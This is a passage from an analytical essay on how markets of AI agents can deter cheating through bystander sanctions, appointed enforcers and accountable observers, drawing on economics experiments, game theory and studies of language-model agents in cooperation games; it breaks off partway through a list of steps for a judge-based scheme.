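Observers sometimes punish agents that have complied, and this matters most when violations are rare. In the comparison of victims with bystanders, bystanders spent about 0.6 points punishing each cooperator. If one player in ten defected, cooperators would receive about 65 per cent of all punishment by bystanders, because they would outnumber defectors nine to one. They would receive 42 per cent of punishment by victims. In the experiment with an outside observer, punishment of cooperators was much rarer, and the same calculation gives about a fifth. The set-up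 evidently has a large effect, so a designer has to measure misdirected sanctions rather than assume they are negligible.

Some groups punish cooperators systematically. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had people in different societies play a public goods game in fixed groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player had 20 tokens and could put some into a pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, and players could then punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that how much people punished high contributors varied across societies, and that sanctions lost their disciplinary value where this was common. One explanation Teo describes is that free riders retaliate against the cooperators who punished them. The players were affected parties, so the finding does not show what neutral bystanders would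 do.

To make contributing profitable, players must punish low contributors more than high contributors. Each token put into the pot costs the contributor 0.6, because 0.4 comes back, and each punishment point removes 3 tokens. Contributing therefore pays only if each extra token spares the contributor at least 0.2 points of punishment. If players punish everyone equally, contributing has no advantage, however much they spend on punishment. If they punish high contributors more, they make free riding even more profitable relative to contributing.

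### Language-model agents as observers

Cross and colleagues repeated Jordan and colleagues' experiment with agents based on the language model GPT-4o. An observer could pay $2 to take $6 from a player whom the researchers had programmed to share nothing. 64.8 per cent of agents punished the player when they knew that their next partner would learn of their decision, compared with 48.9 per cent when the decision stayed private. Cross and colleagues attribute the difference of 16 percentage points to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to intrinsic motives.

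The public rate is above the limit of one half calculated earlier, and the private rate is below it. If the 101 agents refused listed violators as often as these agents punished in public, an agent would have to expect between three and four more trades for the list to deter it. At the private rate, the list would never deter it. But a refusal, unlike a $2 payment, can protect the observer, so this comparison shows only how much a moderate drop in participation could matter.

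The rates also depend on which personas the researchers wrote for the agents. These were short descriptions of a person's background and character, and without them every agent punished.

In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), four models played the observer in a dictator game adapted from Fehr and Fischbacher's. The dictator divided 30 points, and an observer with 10 points could reduce the dictator's share to nothing at a price of 0 to 9 points. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the price rose. The models punished more often than people and were less sensitive to the price. They accepted an equal split, but their punishment rose sharply at 16 to 14 and stayed high for more unequal divisions. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more as the price rose. The two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved more like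 people.

Asking the agents to report their emotions made them punish more, so a test that includes this question would overestimate how often the same agents punish without it. The jump at 16 to 14 also suggests a risk in markets where small lapses are common, because an observer that takes everything from a partner who fell one point short may do more harm than the lapse.

Other models don't punish at all. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve freely available models through classic experiments, including a public goods game much like the one described above. Agents bought punishment in a median of 97 per cent of runs, but two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never did. The option to punish usually raises contributions among people, but final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed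 a comparison, and fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

Teo found something similar in the Qwen 2.5 family, whose members differ mainly in size. At every size, last-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment than without it. In the human data Teo used for comparison, they were higher with punishment, at 15.2 tokens compared with 3.0 without it.

Some of the smaller models punished high contributors more. With each extra token a player contributed, the punishment it received rose by 0.62 at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 0.54 at 7 billion and 0.41 at 14 billion. There was no such pattern at 3 billion, and at 32 billion punishment fell by 0.25 per extra token. Retaliation does not explain the pattern, since agents punished in one round were hardly more likely to punish others in the next.

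If these figures count punishment points, the largest model narrowly exceeded the threshold of 0.2, so contributing should have left its agents better off. They still contributed slightly less. Sanctions can therefore fail either because observers punish the wrong agents or because violators don't respond to their losses.

Teo treats the result about high contributors as provisional. It changed with the wording of the prompt, and the program that read the agents' answers counted any reply it could not parse as no punishment. In both public goods studies, the punishers were group members rather than bystanders.

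### What such simulations can show

These simulations are weak evidence about people. Cross and colleagues chose the parts of their agents by checking which combination reproduced Jordan and colleagues' findings, so the match is no surprise. The agents also behaved far more uniformly than people, whose amounts entrusted to punishers varied about three times as much as the agents' did. The prediction that people punish less in private is new, but Cross and colleagues had not tested it on people. Researchers can use simulations like these to choose which experiment to run next, but not in place of the experiment.

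A model's training data may also describe the experiment it takes part in. Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the payoffs so that the well-known result was no longer the profitable one. In one such game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. Only one of the twelve models rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. A designer can't predict what such an agent will do as an observer just from how much it would lose by imposing the sanction.

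Deployed agents don't need to resemble people, so a simulation can be direct evidence about them, provided that it uses the same model, instructions and choices as the real system. Small changes can matter a great deal. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, and telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its rate by 99 points. The models in all of these studies are also older or much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so their exact rates are of little use now.

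Software has one advantage over people as an observer, because its operator can instruct it to act. In their experiments, Ye and Steinhardt instructed agents to report any violations they saw, and the compliant agents used the reporting channel honestly. Reporting took them almost no effort, and the platform carried out the removal. But in an open market, each operator writes its own agent's instructions. An operator that bears the burden of every sanction has a reason to leave that instruction out and let others enforce the norm. The designer can then make sanctions less burdensome, penalise agents that fail to impose them, or appoint an enforcer.

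### How to estimate whether observers will act

The most reliable estimate comes from planting violations in the market, or in a close copy of it, and counting the responses. The following steps avoid the main errors in the studies above.

1. **Choose observers with no stake.** Victims and competitors of the violator could make bystanders look more willing than they are.
2. **Use the real sanction at its real price.** If observers will have to give up profitable trades, the test should offer them such trades. They should also have their ordinary work to do, so that punishing is not the only way to take part.
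3. **Plant compliant behaviour too.** What deters cheating is the average loss of violators minus the average loss of compliant agents. A test that contains only violations can't measure the second figure.
4. **Vary the number of observers.** If two observers together impose much less than twice what one does, they are leaving the work to each other. Ye and Steinhardt found that raising the number of agents from 16 to 64 made no meaningful difference to how often agents filed false reports, but honest reports may behave differently.
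5. **Mix the models.** If each observer acts independently in 58.7 per cent of cases, as Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders did, the chance that two both stay silent is 17 per cent. If both run a model that never punishes, it is 100 per cent. Fifty copies of one model may be worth little more than a single observer.
6. **Compare public with private sanctions.** If observers act only when later partners can see it, the record has to show who imposed each sanction.
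7. **Plant enough violations.** If observers respond to 30 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent, which doesn't settle whether it is above one half. With 120 responses to 200 violations, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 per cent. The violations should differ in wording and circumstances, since 200 copies of one prompt measure little more than the response to that prompt.
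8. **Repeat the test when the agents change.** A new model, a rewritten instruction or a higher price for sanctions can each change the rate. The agents that were willing to act last month may no longer be the ones in the market.

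## Whether to leave sanctions to many agents or to appoint one enforcer

Bystanders often sanction too weakly to deter cheating, and each operator can leave sanctioning to the others. A market can avoid both problems by appointing one agent or organisation to impose penalties. If that enforcer can take money from a violator's deposit, the penalty no longer depends on how often the violator will trade again or how many partners read its record. But the enforcer still has to find violations, and an agent it punishes by mistake bears the full penalty.

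### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent gains g by cheating, and the enforcer's penalty is F. The enforcer penalises a violator with probability p and a compliant agent with probability f. A cheat expects to lose p × F, and an honest agent expects to lose f × F. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if

(p − f) × F ≥ g.

Take a gain of 10, a penalty of 40 and an enforcer that penalises 30 per cent of violators.

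| Compliant agents penalised (f) | (p − f) × F | Is cheating deterred? | Smallest penalty that deters | Honest agent's expected loss at F = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | yes | 33.3 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 11.2 | yes | 35.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.06 | 9.6 | no | 41.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.15 | 6.0 | no | 66.7 | 6.0 |

An enforcer that wrongly penalises 6 honest agents in 100 instead of 2 loses its deterrent effect, even if it catches as many violators as before. A larger penalty can restore deterrence as long as the enforcer penalises violators at a higher rate than honest agents, but honest agents then lose more too, and those that earn little from each trade will leave. The penalty also can't exceed what the agent has deposited or otherwise stands to lose. Accepting weaker evidence catches more violators, but it improves deterrence only if the percentage of violators penalised rises by more points than the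 percentage of honest agents penalised.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) derived an equivalent condition in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* and tested it with a theft game in Milan. A participant with €10 could take €10 from another. A caught thief paid a €10 fine but kept the stolen money, so under perfect enforcement a thief gained nothing. Even then, 29.2 per cent of the 48 participants stole. The share rose to 81.3 per cent when half of all thefts went unpunished, and to 86.5 per cent when the system fined every thief but also half of those who had not stolen. In both cases (p − f) × F was €5, half of the €10 gain from theft.

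In a second study with 144 other participants, the difference was larger: 75.0 per cent stole when the system missed half of the thefts, and 91.7 per cent when it fined half of the honest participants. Rizzolli and Stanca traced this to how much money people had left. A wrongly fined participant ended with nothing, while a thief who escaped had €20, and €10 matters more to someone who has little. When they changed the starting amounts to remove this effect, false penalties weakened deterrence no more than missed thefts did. In a market for AI agents, an operator whose whole deposit is at stake would probably react more strongly to false penalties than a company that runs a thousand agents.

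Some false penalties leave deterrence unchanged. An enforcer that sometimes blames agent 1 for what agent 57 did may do so whether or not agent 1 also cheats. The risk then adds the same amount to p and f, so the difference between them doesn't change. *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) illustrates this with speed cameras. Inaccurate speed readings weaken the reason to drive slowly, but misread number plates do not, because a driver can receive somebody else's fine at any speed.

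A designer estimating f for the deterrence condition should therefore count only cases in which the enforcer misjudged the agent's own work. Mistaken identity still harms honest agents, and it can lower p if the enforcer stops looking for the real violator. Lando also points out that false penalties can make people more careful when they can choose how far to stay within a rule. A driver who distrusts a speed camera may drive well below the limit. Similarly, an AI service facing a careless enforcer might run unnecessary checks on its work, and its clients would pay for them.

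### Why the other agents should carry on cooperating

The condition assumes that the enforcer acts. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) studies an enforcer that punishes only when doing so is in its own interest. Several producers each contribute to a common benefit, and the enforcer can spend resources to hurt a producer that contributes too little. The enforcer shares in the benefit and punishes only to protect it, because all producers permanently stop contributing if it lets a violation pass. Acemoglu and Wolitzky ask which combination of punishment by the enforcer and withdrawal by the producers sustains the most cooperation.

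If the enforcer is effective enough, the best arrangement is for the enforcer alone to punish violations, without the producers taking part. It punishes the violator once, and everybody cooperates again in the next round. This is surprising, since a violator would presumably suffer more if the other producers also stopped cooperating.

An example shows the difficulty. Ten producers each give every other member of the group a benefit of 1 per round, and δ is 0.9. The enforcer can expect 10 in each of nine further rounds, so it will spend up to 90 on a punishment to keep that income. Now suppose the nine other producers also withhold their contributions for one round after a violation. The violator loses 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. But the enforcer loses 8.1 too, so it will spend only 81.9. Whether the violator ends up worse off depends on how much harm the enforcer does with each unit it spends:

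| | Each unit spent takes 3 from the violator | Each unit spent takes 0.5 from the violator |
|---|---|---|
| **Others carry on cooperating** | 270 | 45 |
| **Others withhold for one round** | 253.8 | 49.05 |

If the violator loses at least 1 unit for each unit the enforcer spends, withdrawal by the others reduces the largest penalty the enforcer has reason to impose. The enforcer's spending includes the work of investigating and proving the violation as well as the sanction itself. An enforcer that reads a log and deducts money from a deposit will easily meet this threshold, but one that has to reconstruct each disputed job by hand may not.

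Punishing an agent repeatedly for the same violation doesn't help, because the agent would have less reason to cooperate while the punishment continues. In the model, an agent that is punished once and then has to contribute in full is at least as badly off as one that is punished repeatedly while contributing nothing.

### When a mixture is better

Below the dividing line, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the enforcer should still punish once, but the producers should add a sanction of their own. In the basic model, that sanction lasts one round, in which the violator contributes in full while the others cut back. If the producers can exclude the violator alone, they do that instead of cutting back. When the enforcer is almost powerless, the threat that everyone will stop cooperating works nearly as well without the enforcer.

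The argument against a mixture depends on the enforcer losing income when others withdraw. In the model's large-group version, producers can't single out the violator because they choose how much to contribute before they know whom they will meet. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that if producers could single out the violator, they might punish it more harshly without reducing the enforcer's income. Agents can do this in the market of 101 agents with a public list. If the enforcer is funded by a small fee on every trade, it loses very little when the others refuse to deal with agent 1. A fine and a refusal to trade can then reinforce each other, whereas a general loss of trust after each violation would reduce the fees that pay for enforcement.

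An appointed enforcer also gives up productive work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that a group is better off without one if the first unit spent on punishment takes no more than (1−δ)/(1+δk) from the violator, where δ is the discount factor and k is the number of remaining producers. For k = 10 and δ = 0.9, this threshold is only 0.01, so almost any enforcer might be worth considering. For k = 2 and δ = 0.5, it is 0.25. The case for an enforcer is therefore strongest in large groups whose members expect to interact for a long time. It is stronger still if software lets one enforcer monitor many trades at once.

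The enforcer also makes cooperation less vulnerable to accidents. With spreading distrust, one mistake was enough to set off a collapse, and 101 agents with an error rate of 1 per cent make about one mistake per round. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if an agent makes a mistake and the enforcer fails to respond. If the enforcer overlooks 1 per cent of mistakes, this happens about once in 100 rounds.

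These results assume that everyone who observes an action sees it correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave observation errors to later work, so a designer has to check the deterrence condition separately. The threat that keeps their enforcer honest is also drastic, and a market would need a less destructive response to an idle or corrupt enforcer.

### One judge and many enforcers

A market can also appoint someone to judge violations and leave the sanctions to ordinary agents. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models this with one seller and two buyers. Suppose each buyer pays 10 in advance, an honest delivery takes 6 to produce, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The seller gains 6 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer stays away for one round, the seller loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6 today, so cheating is still profitable. If both buyers stay away, the loss is worth 7.2 today,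 and the seller is better off delivering.

In general, with price P and production cost c, one boycotting buyer is too few and two are enough if c lies between δP/(1+δ) and 2δP/(1+2δ). In the example, that range is 4.7 to 6.4.

The buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A late delivery may ruin one buyer's business and make no difference to the other's, and neither buyer can predict how the other will judge it. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a public institution that classifies deliveries as wrongful or not but has no power to punish anyone. Both buyers use its verdict to decide when to boycott, and the seller can predict that verdict.

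The buyer that was not cheated still has to give up a profitable purchase, because a boycott fails unless both buyers take part. If it does not join the boycott, the seller and the other buyer conclude that it no longer finds the system worth supporting, and the protection ends for everyone.

Whether that protection is worth a boycott depends on how often the buyer needs it. Suppose a good delivery is worth 12 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the buyer is sure that the other buyer will join the boycott.

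- If an undeterred seller would cheat it in 10 per cent of orders, each purchase is worth only 0.8 on average without protection. Full protection would add 1.2 per round, or 10.8 over nine further rounds. The boycott is worthwhile even if the institution recognises only about 7 per cent of what this buyer considers cheating.
- If the seller would cheat it in 2 per cent of orders, the buyer gives up 1.76 for protection worth at most 2.16. The institution must then share its view in at least 81 per cent of cases.
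- At 1 per cent, no boycott is worthwhile, however good the institution's judgement.

The first buyers to drop out will therefore be those that sellers rarely cheat. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the institution's rules must be general, stable and open to new kinds of complaint, because a buyer has no reason to join a boycott now if the rules may not protect it later. A market can act on this by publishing the reasons for each verdict and giving notice before it changes a rule.

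The boycott is harder to extend from two buyers to a hundred. Each of two buyers knows that the boycott depends on their taking part, but when there are a hundred, one buyer's absence from it hardly affects the seller and others may not notice, so each has less reason to join. An appointed enforcer avoids this problem. But if a central body can't seize anything, for instance because agents hold no deposits, the only shared enforcement available may be to publish verdicts and let each agent refuse to deal with offenders.

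### Whether outside enforcement weakens trust

Some economists and lawyers object that outside enforcement can damage the trust between partners. If people keep their promises only to avoid a penalty, they may stop when the penalty disappears. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* describes earlier research in which people whose contracts or sanctions had ended were less trusting and less trustworthy than people who had never had any. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) found that people performed contracts more often when enforcement was strong or weak than when it was in between.

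Scott and Stephan extend the argument to treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*. They argue that coercion by outsiders and enforcement by the parties themselves can work against each other, and that the best arrangement for some agreements limits or excludes coercion.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In a simulated online market, *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* found that reputation systems, unlike contracts or repeated dealings with the same partner, could strengthen people's general trust in others. Repeated dealings are the main form of direct enforcement, so the objection applies to a partner's own threats as well as to outside enforcers. Panganiban (2015) found in a laboratory experiment that trust increased as third-party enforcement of contracts became stronger.

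The findings are compatible if enforcement makes people more willing to trust while it lasts but less willing once it ends. In that case, the main danger for a designer is removing an enforcer, for example at the end of a trial.

All of these studies concern people. A language-model agent may have no motive of its own that enforcement could displace, but it can read in its history that partners behaved well only under threat. The people who write its instructions can also react to enforcement. A designer can measure the effect by running two copies of the market, one without an enforcer and one whose enforcer is removed halfway through, and comparing how the agents behave after the removal.

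### A comparison with six language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among the same AI agents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that did not. They instructed every agent to maximise its own points and tested all combinations of models in four games:

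- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the same as in the market of 101 agents.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and both receive the lower one. The player who named it gets $2 more and the other $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest, and the other whether to share the returns. They choose at the same time.
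- **Public goods game.** Three players can each contribute to a pot, and each contributed point returns half a point to every player.

In the baseline, agents played once, with no mechanism to support cooperation. With repeated play, they kept the same partners, could see the last three rounds, and played another round with probability δ = 0.8. With a reputation record, they changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in its last three rounds. A longer version of the record also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done, and so on.

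The last two mechanisms changed the game. A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that hands over its decision, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. An agent then gets 2 if both delegate, and it never does worse by delegating than by defecting on its own. A contract makes payments between the agents depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the partner does.

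The agents had to design these mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and then all of them voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes became available, with ties broken at random. Agents could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled payoffs from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates). They also simulated 1,000 steps of competition, in which models that earned more became more common.

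| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after competition |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated play** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Record of the partner's actions** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Record that also covers earlier partners** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost all the time. Contracts and mediators worked well partly because one good proposal is enough for a whole group. In most games, the agents unanimously approved at least one proposal 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest, which explains much of contracts' advantage over mediators.

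Agents did not gain equally from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting. A market that relies on contracts may therefore need limits on what one agent can persuade another to sign.

### Why the record did so little

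The poor result for the reputation record counts against the idea that visibility alone will stabilise a norm. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational agents, and that a δ of 0.8 and three rounds of history are more than enough in their games. The agents could see how their partners had behaved and had enough to gain from a good reputation, but cooperation recovered less than a third of what universal defection would have lost.

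The agents' choices suggest why. They defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had defected in the previous round, as a sanction requires. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record did little to win an agent cooperation. The agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players when explaining 58 per cent of their decisions under the reputation mechanisms, more often than under any other mechanism.

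The record listed actions but not whether they were justified. Each agent had to decide whether a partner's earlier defection was a violation or a justified refusal, and to guess how later partners would judge its own response. The longer record contained much of the information needed to tell the two apart, but no rule for using it, and cooperation was slightly lower. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was higher with shorter histories and with a lower δ, even though a lower δ weakens the incentive to protect a reputation. The agents were evidently not doing the calculation that makes a record effective in theory.

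This counts against a record on its own, but a record that comes with a verdict and an explicit rule may work better. Tewolde and colleagues recommend testing reputation mechanisms that build in social norms. An experiment could show each agent a single good or bad label and tell it that refusing a bad partner is justified. Competition raised the figure for repeated play from 0.59 to 0.99 and could conceivably have helped reputation too, but there are no figures for that combination because the method did not suit a game in which partners keep changing.

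The high scores of mediators and contracts are also only indirect evidence for an appointed enforcer, because both worked without error. The mediator always followed its plan and every defector paid, so p = 1 and f = 0 in the deterrence condition. If an enforcer caught only 30 per cent of defectors and wrongly charged 2 per cent of cooperators, a payment of 2 would mean that defectors could expect to pay only 0.56 more than cooperators, too little to offset a gain of 1. The payment would have to be at least 3.57. Contracts are therefore most promising where software can verify the result, such as whether a file arrived or a program passed its tests, and less so where somebody has to judge the quality of a report.

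Each combination ran only three times, and results vary widely between games, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.23 deserves little weight. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026. Better reasoning might help newer agents see the value of a reputation, or help them exploit a contract's wording. The code is public, so a designer can repeat the comparison with the models that will do the trading.

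### Whether agents choose enforcement for themselves

Agents can be allowed to choose whether to join a group that uses sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without in each of 15 rounds. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. In the sanctioning group, members could then spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The design follows an experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues.

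| | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The models trained to reason at length, in the last three rows, contributed less than the others, and two of them often avoided the sanctioning group. Joining it did not guarantee cooperation, since o3-mini at medium effort always joined and still contributed only about half of its tokens. The o1-preview figures come from a single run, and all of these models date from early 2025 or before.

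In *CoopEval*, the newer models defected when no mechanism was in place, whether or not they reasoned first. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal. An operator's instruction to maximise profit could therefore matter more than whether the model reasons.

All the models gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the reverse. Rewards can support a norm if free riders don't receive them, but they use a lot of resources. With all seven agents in one group, a member that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6, so it loses 15.4. Rewards would have to make up that loss for every contributor in every round. About 5.1 punishment points would cancel a free rider's advantage, and nobody has to spend them while everyone contributes.

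Agents that write their own rules may also leave out punishment. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, had six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, propose rules and vote on them every ten turns. In 30 runs, ten in each of three environments, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. In a public goods game, an automated search for good rules did find rules of this kind, which required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who gave less. These rules scored 0.472 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for the rules that agents had agreed on.

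Niranjani and colleagues think that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. Another possible explanation is the design of the experiment. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the player with the least wealth, so an agent that paid to punish others put its own survival at risk. Only the public goods game, which made up ten of the 30 runs, explicitly offered paid punishment. Even if each group had a 25 per cent chance of proposing it, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance that none of the ten did.

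The groups did accept some penalties. One of their rules set a 5 per cent penalty for contributions below a threshold, and no member had to pay to impose it. Somebody has to collect such a fine, so agents that won't punish each other may still accept an appointed enforcer.

The search produced rules that worked only while the incentives stayed the same. When Niranjani and colleagues lowered the pot's multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, each contribution destroyed value, but the fixed rules still had everyone contribute and punish anyone who didn't. The fixed rules then scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for no rules and 0.536 for rules written by agents that knew the new multiplier. An effective enforcer can therefore do harm if it keeps enforcing an outdated norm.

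Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules found by a search and letting agents amend them as conditions change. In a market with an appointed enforcer, the designer could write the penalty and the standard of evidence into the first version of the rules and let agents vote on which conduct the penalty covers. Each amendment can change the gain from cheating or the enforcer's error rates, so the designer has to recheck the deterrence condition before the amendment takes effect.

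## How to hold the observer accountable

An observer can fail to look for violations, ignore one it has seen, accuse an innocent competitor or sell its verdict, whether it is an enforcer that can seize deposits or an ordinary agent that reads a public record. Someone therefore has to check the observer, but whoever does so can fail in the same ways.

### Why the problem repeats itself

*Why Punish?*, an article on how groups enforce social norms, gives a small example of the problem. Two players have 50 points each. A player who contributes to a joint project gives up all 50, and each player then receives 37.5 points. A contributor can also spend 10 points to take 20 from a partner who contributed nothing.

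| Player's earnings | Partner free rides | Partner contributes but never punishes | Partner contributes and punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free rider** | 50 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| **Contributor that never punishes** | 37.5 | 75 | 75 |
| **Contributor that punishes** | 27.5 | 75 | 75 |

An agent that meets a punisher earns less by free riding than by contributing. If nearly everyone contributes and a free rider can't tell who would punish it, free riding is unprofitable as long as at least 62.5 per cent of the others are punishers. But a punisher earns 10 less than other contributors whenever it meets a free rider, and never earns more. If agents copy whoever earns most, punishing becomes rarer each time free riders appear, and free riding becomes profitable once fewer than 62.5 per cent punish.

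Contributors that never punish are second-order free riders. Others could punish them for it, but doing so also leaves the punisher worse off, so agents would be tempted to leave this task to others too. Researchers' proposed solutions either apply the same rule at every level or make the observer's work worth doing for its own sake.

### Metanorms

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Robert Axelrod (1986) proposed metanorms, under which players punish both violators and anyone who fails to punish a violation. Each of the 20 players in his simulation had a level of boldness, which determined how much risk of being seen it would accept to violate the norm, and a level of vengefulness, which was its probability of punishing a violation it saw. A violator gained 3 points and every other player lost 1. If a player punished the violation, the violator lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2.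 Players with higher scores had more offspring.

With these rules alone, vengefulness put players at a disadvantage and the norm tended to collapse. Axelrod then let players punish silent observers, with the same point losses for punisher and punished, and the norm became established. An observer that stays silent saves 2 points but risks losing 9, so silence is the worse choice on average if the chance of being punished for it is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

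However, the simulation used a single trait to set how readily a player punished both violators and silent observers, so no player could punish violators and leave the observers to others. That may describe angry people fairly well, but a developer can easily write an agent that sanctions violators and ignores silent observers.

The result is also fragile. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, rebuilt the model and got the opposite results when they ran it for longer, slightly changed some parameters or replaced arbitrary assumptions. A plausible reason is the silent drift described earlier for tit for tat.

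Kendal, Feldman and Aoki (2006), in *Cultural coevolution of norm adoption and enforcement when punishers are rewarded*, found that a population in which everyone follows the norm can be stable with many different shares of punishers, which leaves room for that share to drift. They also compared two metanorms, rewarding punishers and penalizing non-punishers, and found that norm-following and punishing usually spread together under a wider range of conditions with the reward. In a market, however, rewarding each punishment also gives agents a reason to invent violations.

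In a 2010 evolutionary model by Carpenter and Matthews, bystanders respond to violations that don't affect them. Norms of punishing survive in one of the model's two stable states, so a population's starting point can determine whether bystanders keep enforcing the norm. A designer could influence the starting point by launching a market with many agents that already punish violations.

There is some evidence that people apply metanorms. Martin and colleagues (2019), cited in Krügel and Maaser's *Cooperation and Norm-Enforcement under Impartial vs. Competitive Sanctions* (2020), found that people sanction bystanders for failing to punish more often than they sanction victims for it. This suggests people see punishing as a duty for bystanders but a choice for victims.

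### One rule for every deviation

In *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003) argue that legal scholars created much of the regress by treating tit for tat as the standard strategy. Under tit for tat, agent 3 has no reason to punish agent 1 for cheating agent 2. Mahoney and Sanchirico instead propose "defect-for-deviate", in which an agent defects against any other that has deviated from the rule. Cooperating with a deviator is itself a deviation, as it is under Bendor and Swistak's conformity, so the same rule applies at every level.

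*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) analyses a version that looks back only one round. It works much like Friedman and Resnick's one-bit label and has the same threshold of δ ≥ 1/2 in the 101-agent market. Suppose agent 1 has cheated and now delivers in full to make amends. Agent 3 does better to punish agent 1 by defecting, which earns 3, than to cooperate, which earns 2. If agent 3 cooperates, it also loses 2 in its next trade, when it has to make amends itself.

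Sanctions that require a sacrifice from the observer are harder to secure. Suppose agent 3 loses 1 by refusing a profitable trade. If it trades anyway, it is caught with probability q and then loses 2 in the next trade. Refusing is worthwhile only if 2δq ≥ 1, so at δ = 0.9, q must be at least 0.56. More than half of all failures to sanction must therefore be detected, but a failure to act usually leaves less evidence than a violation does. A market can solve this by logging every lookup, since the log shows that agent 3 saw the listing and traded anyway.

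Mahoney and Sanchirico themselves doubt that the theory is a good guide to real enforcement. It requires players to keep believing that everyone follows the rule even after somebody has plainly broken it. Agent 3 will sanction agent 1 only if it expects others to sanction agent 3 for failing to. If the violation makes agent 3 doubt that more than half of its later partners will respond, a bad listing no longer threatens it, as the calculation for unresponsive partners showed. They therefore argue that law is necessary to sustain cooperation, and doesn't merely help people reach it.

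In an AI market, the operator can reduce this doubt by publishing how often agents have responded to violations in tests. The agents don't need to disapprove of cheating to respond to it. *Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen, 2005) points out that third-party enforcement can in theory exist as a convention, without any belief that the behaviour is wrong.

### The law merchant, move by move

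Both metanorms and defect-for-deviate rely on observers knowing what happened. Milgrom and colleagues also model the opposite case, in which traders never meet the same partner twice and know only their own history. Without an institution, every trader in their model always cheats. They then add a "law merchant", a judge who settles disputes and keeps records but can't force anyone to pay.

The six moves below use the payoffs of the 101-agent market, with illustrative prices of 0.2 for a query, 0.5 for an appeal and 1.5 for a judgment.

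1. **Query.** Before trading, each agent can pay the judge 0.2 to learn whether its partner has an unpaid judgment. Both partners see who asked and what the answer was.
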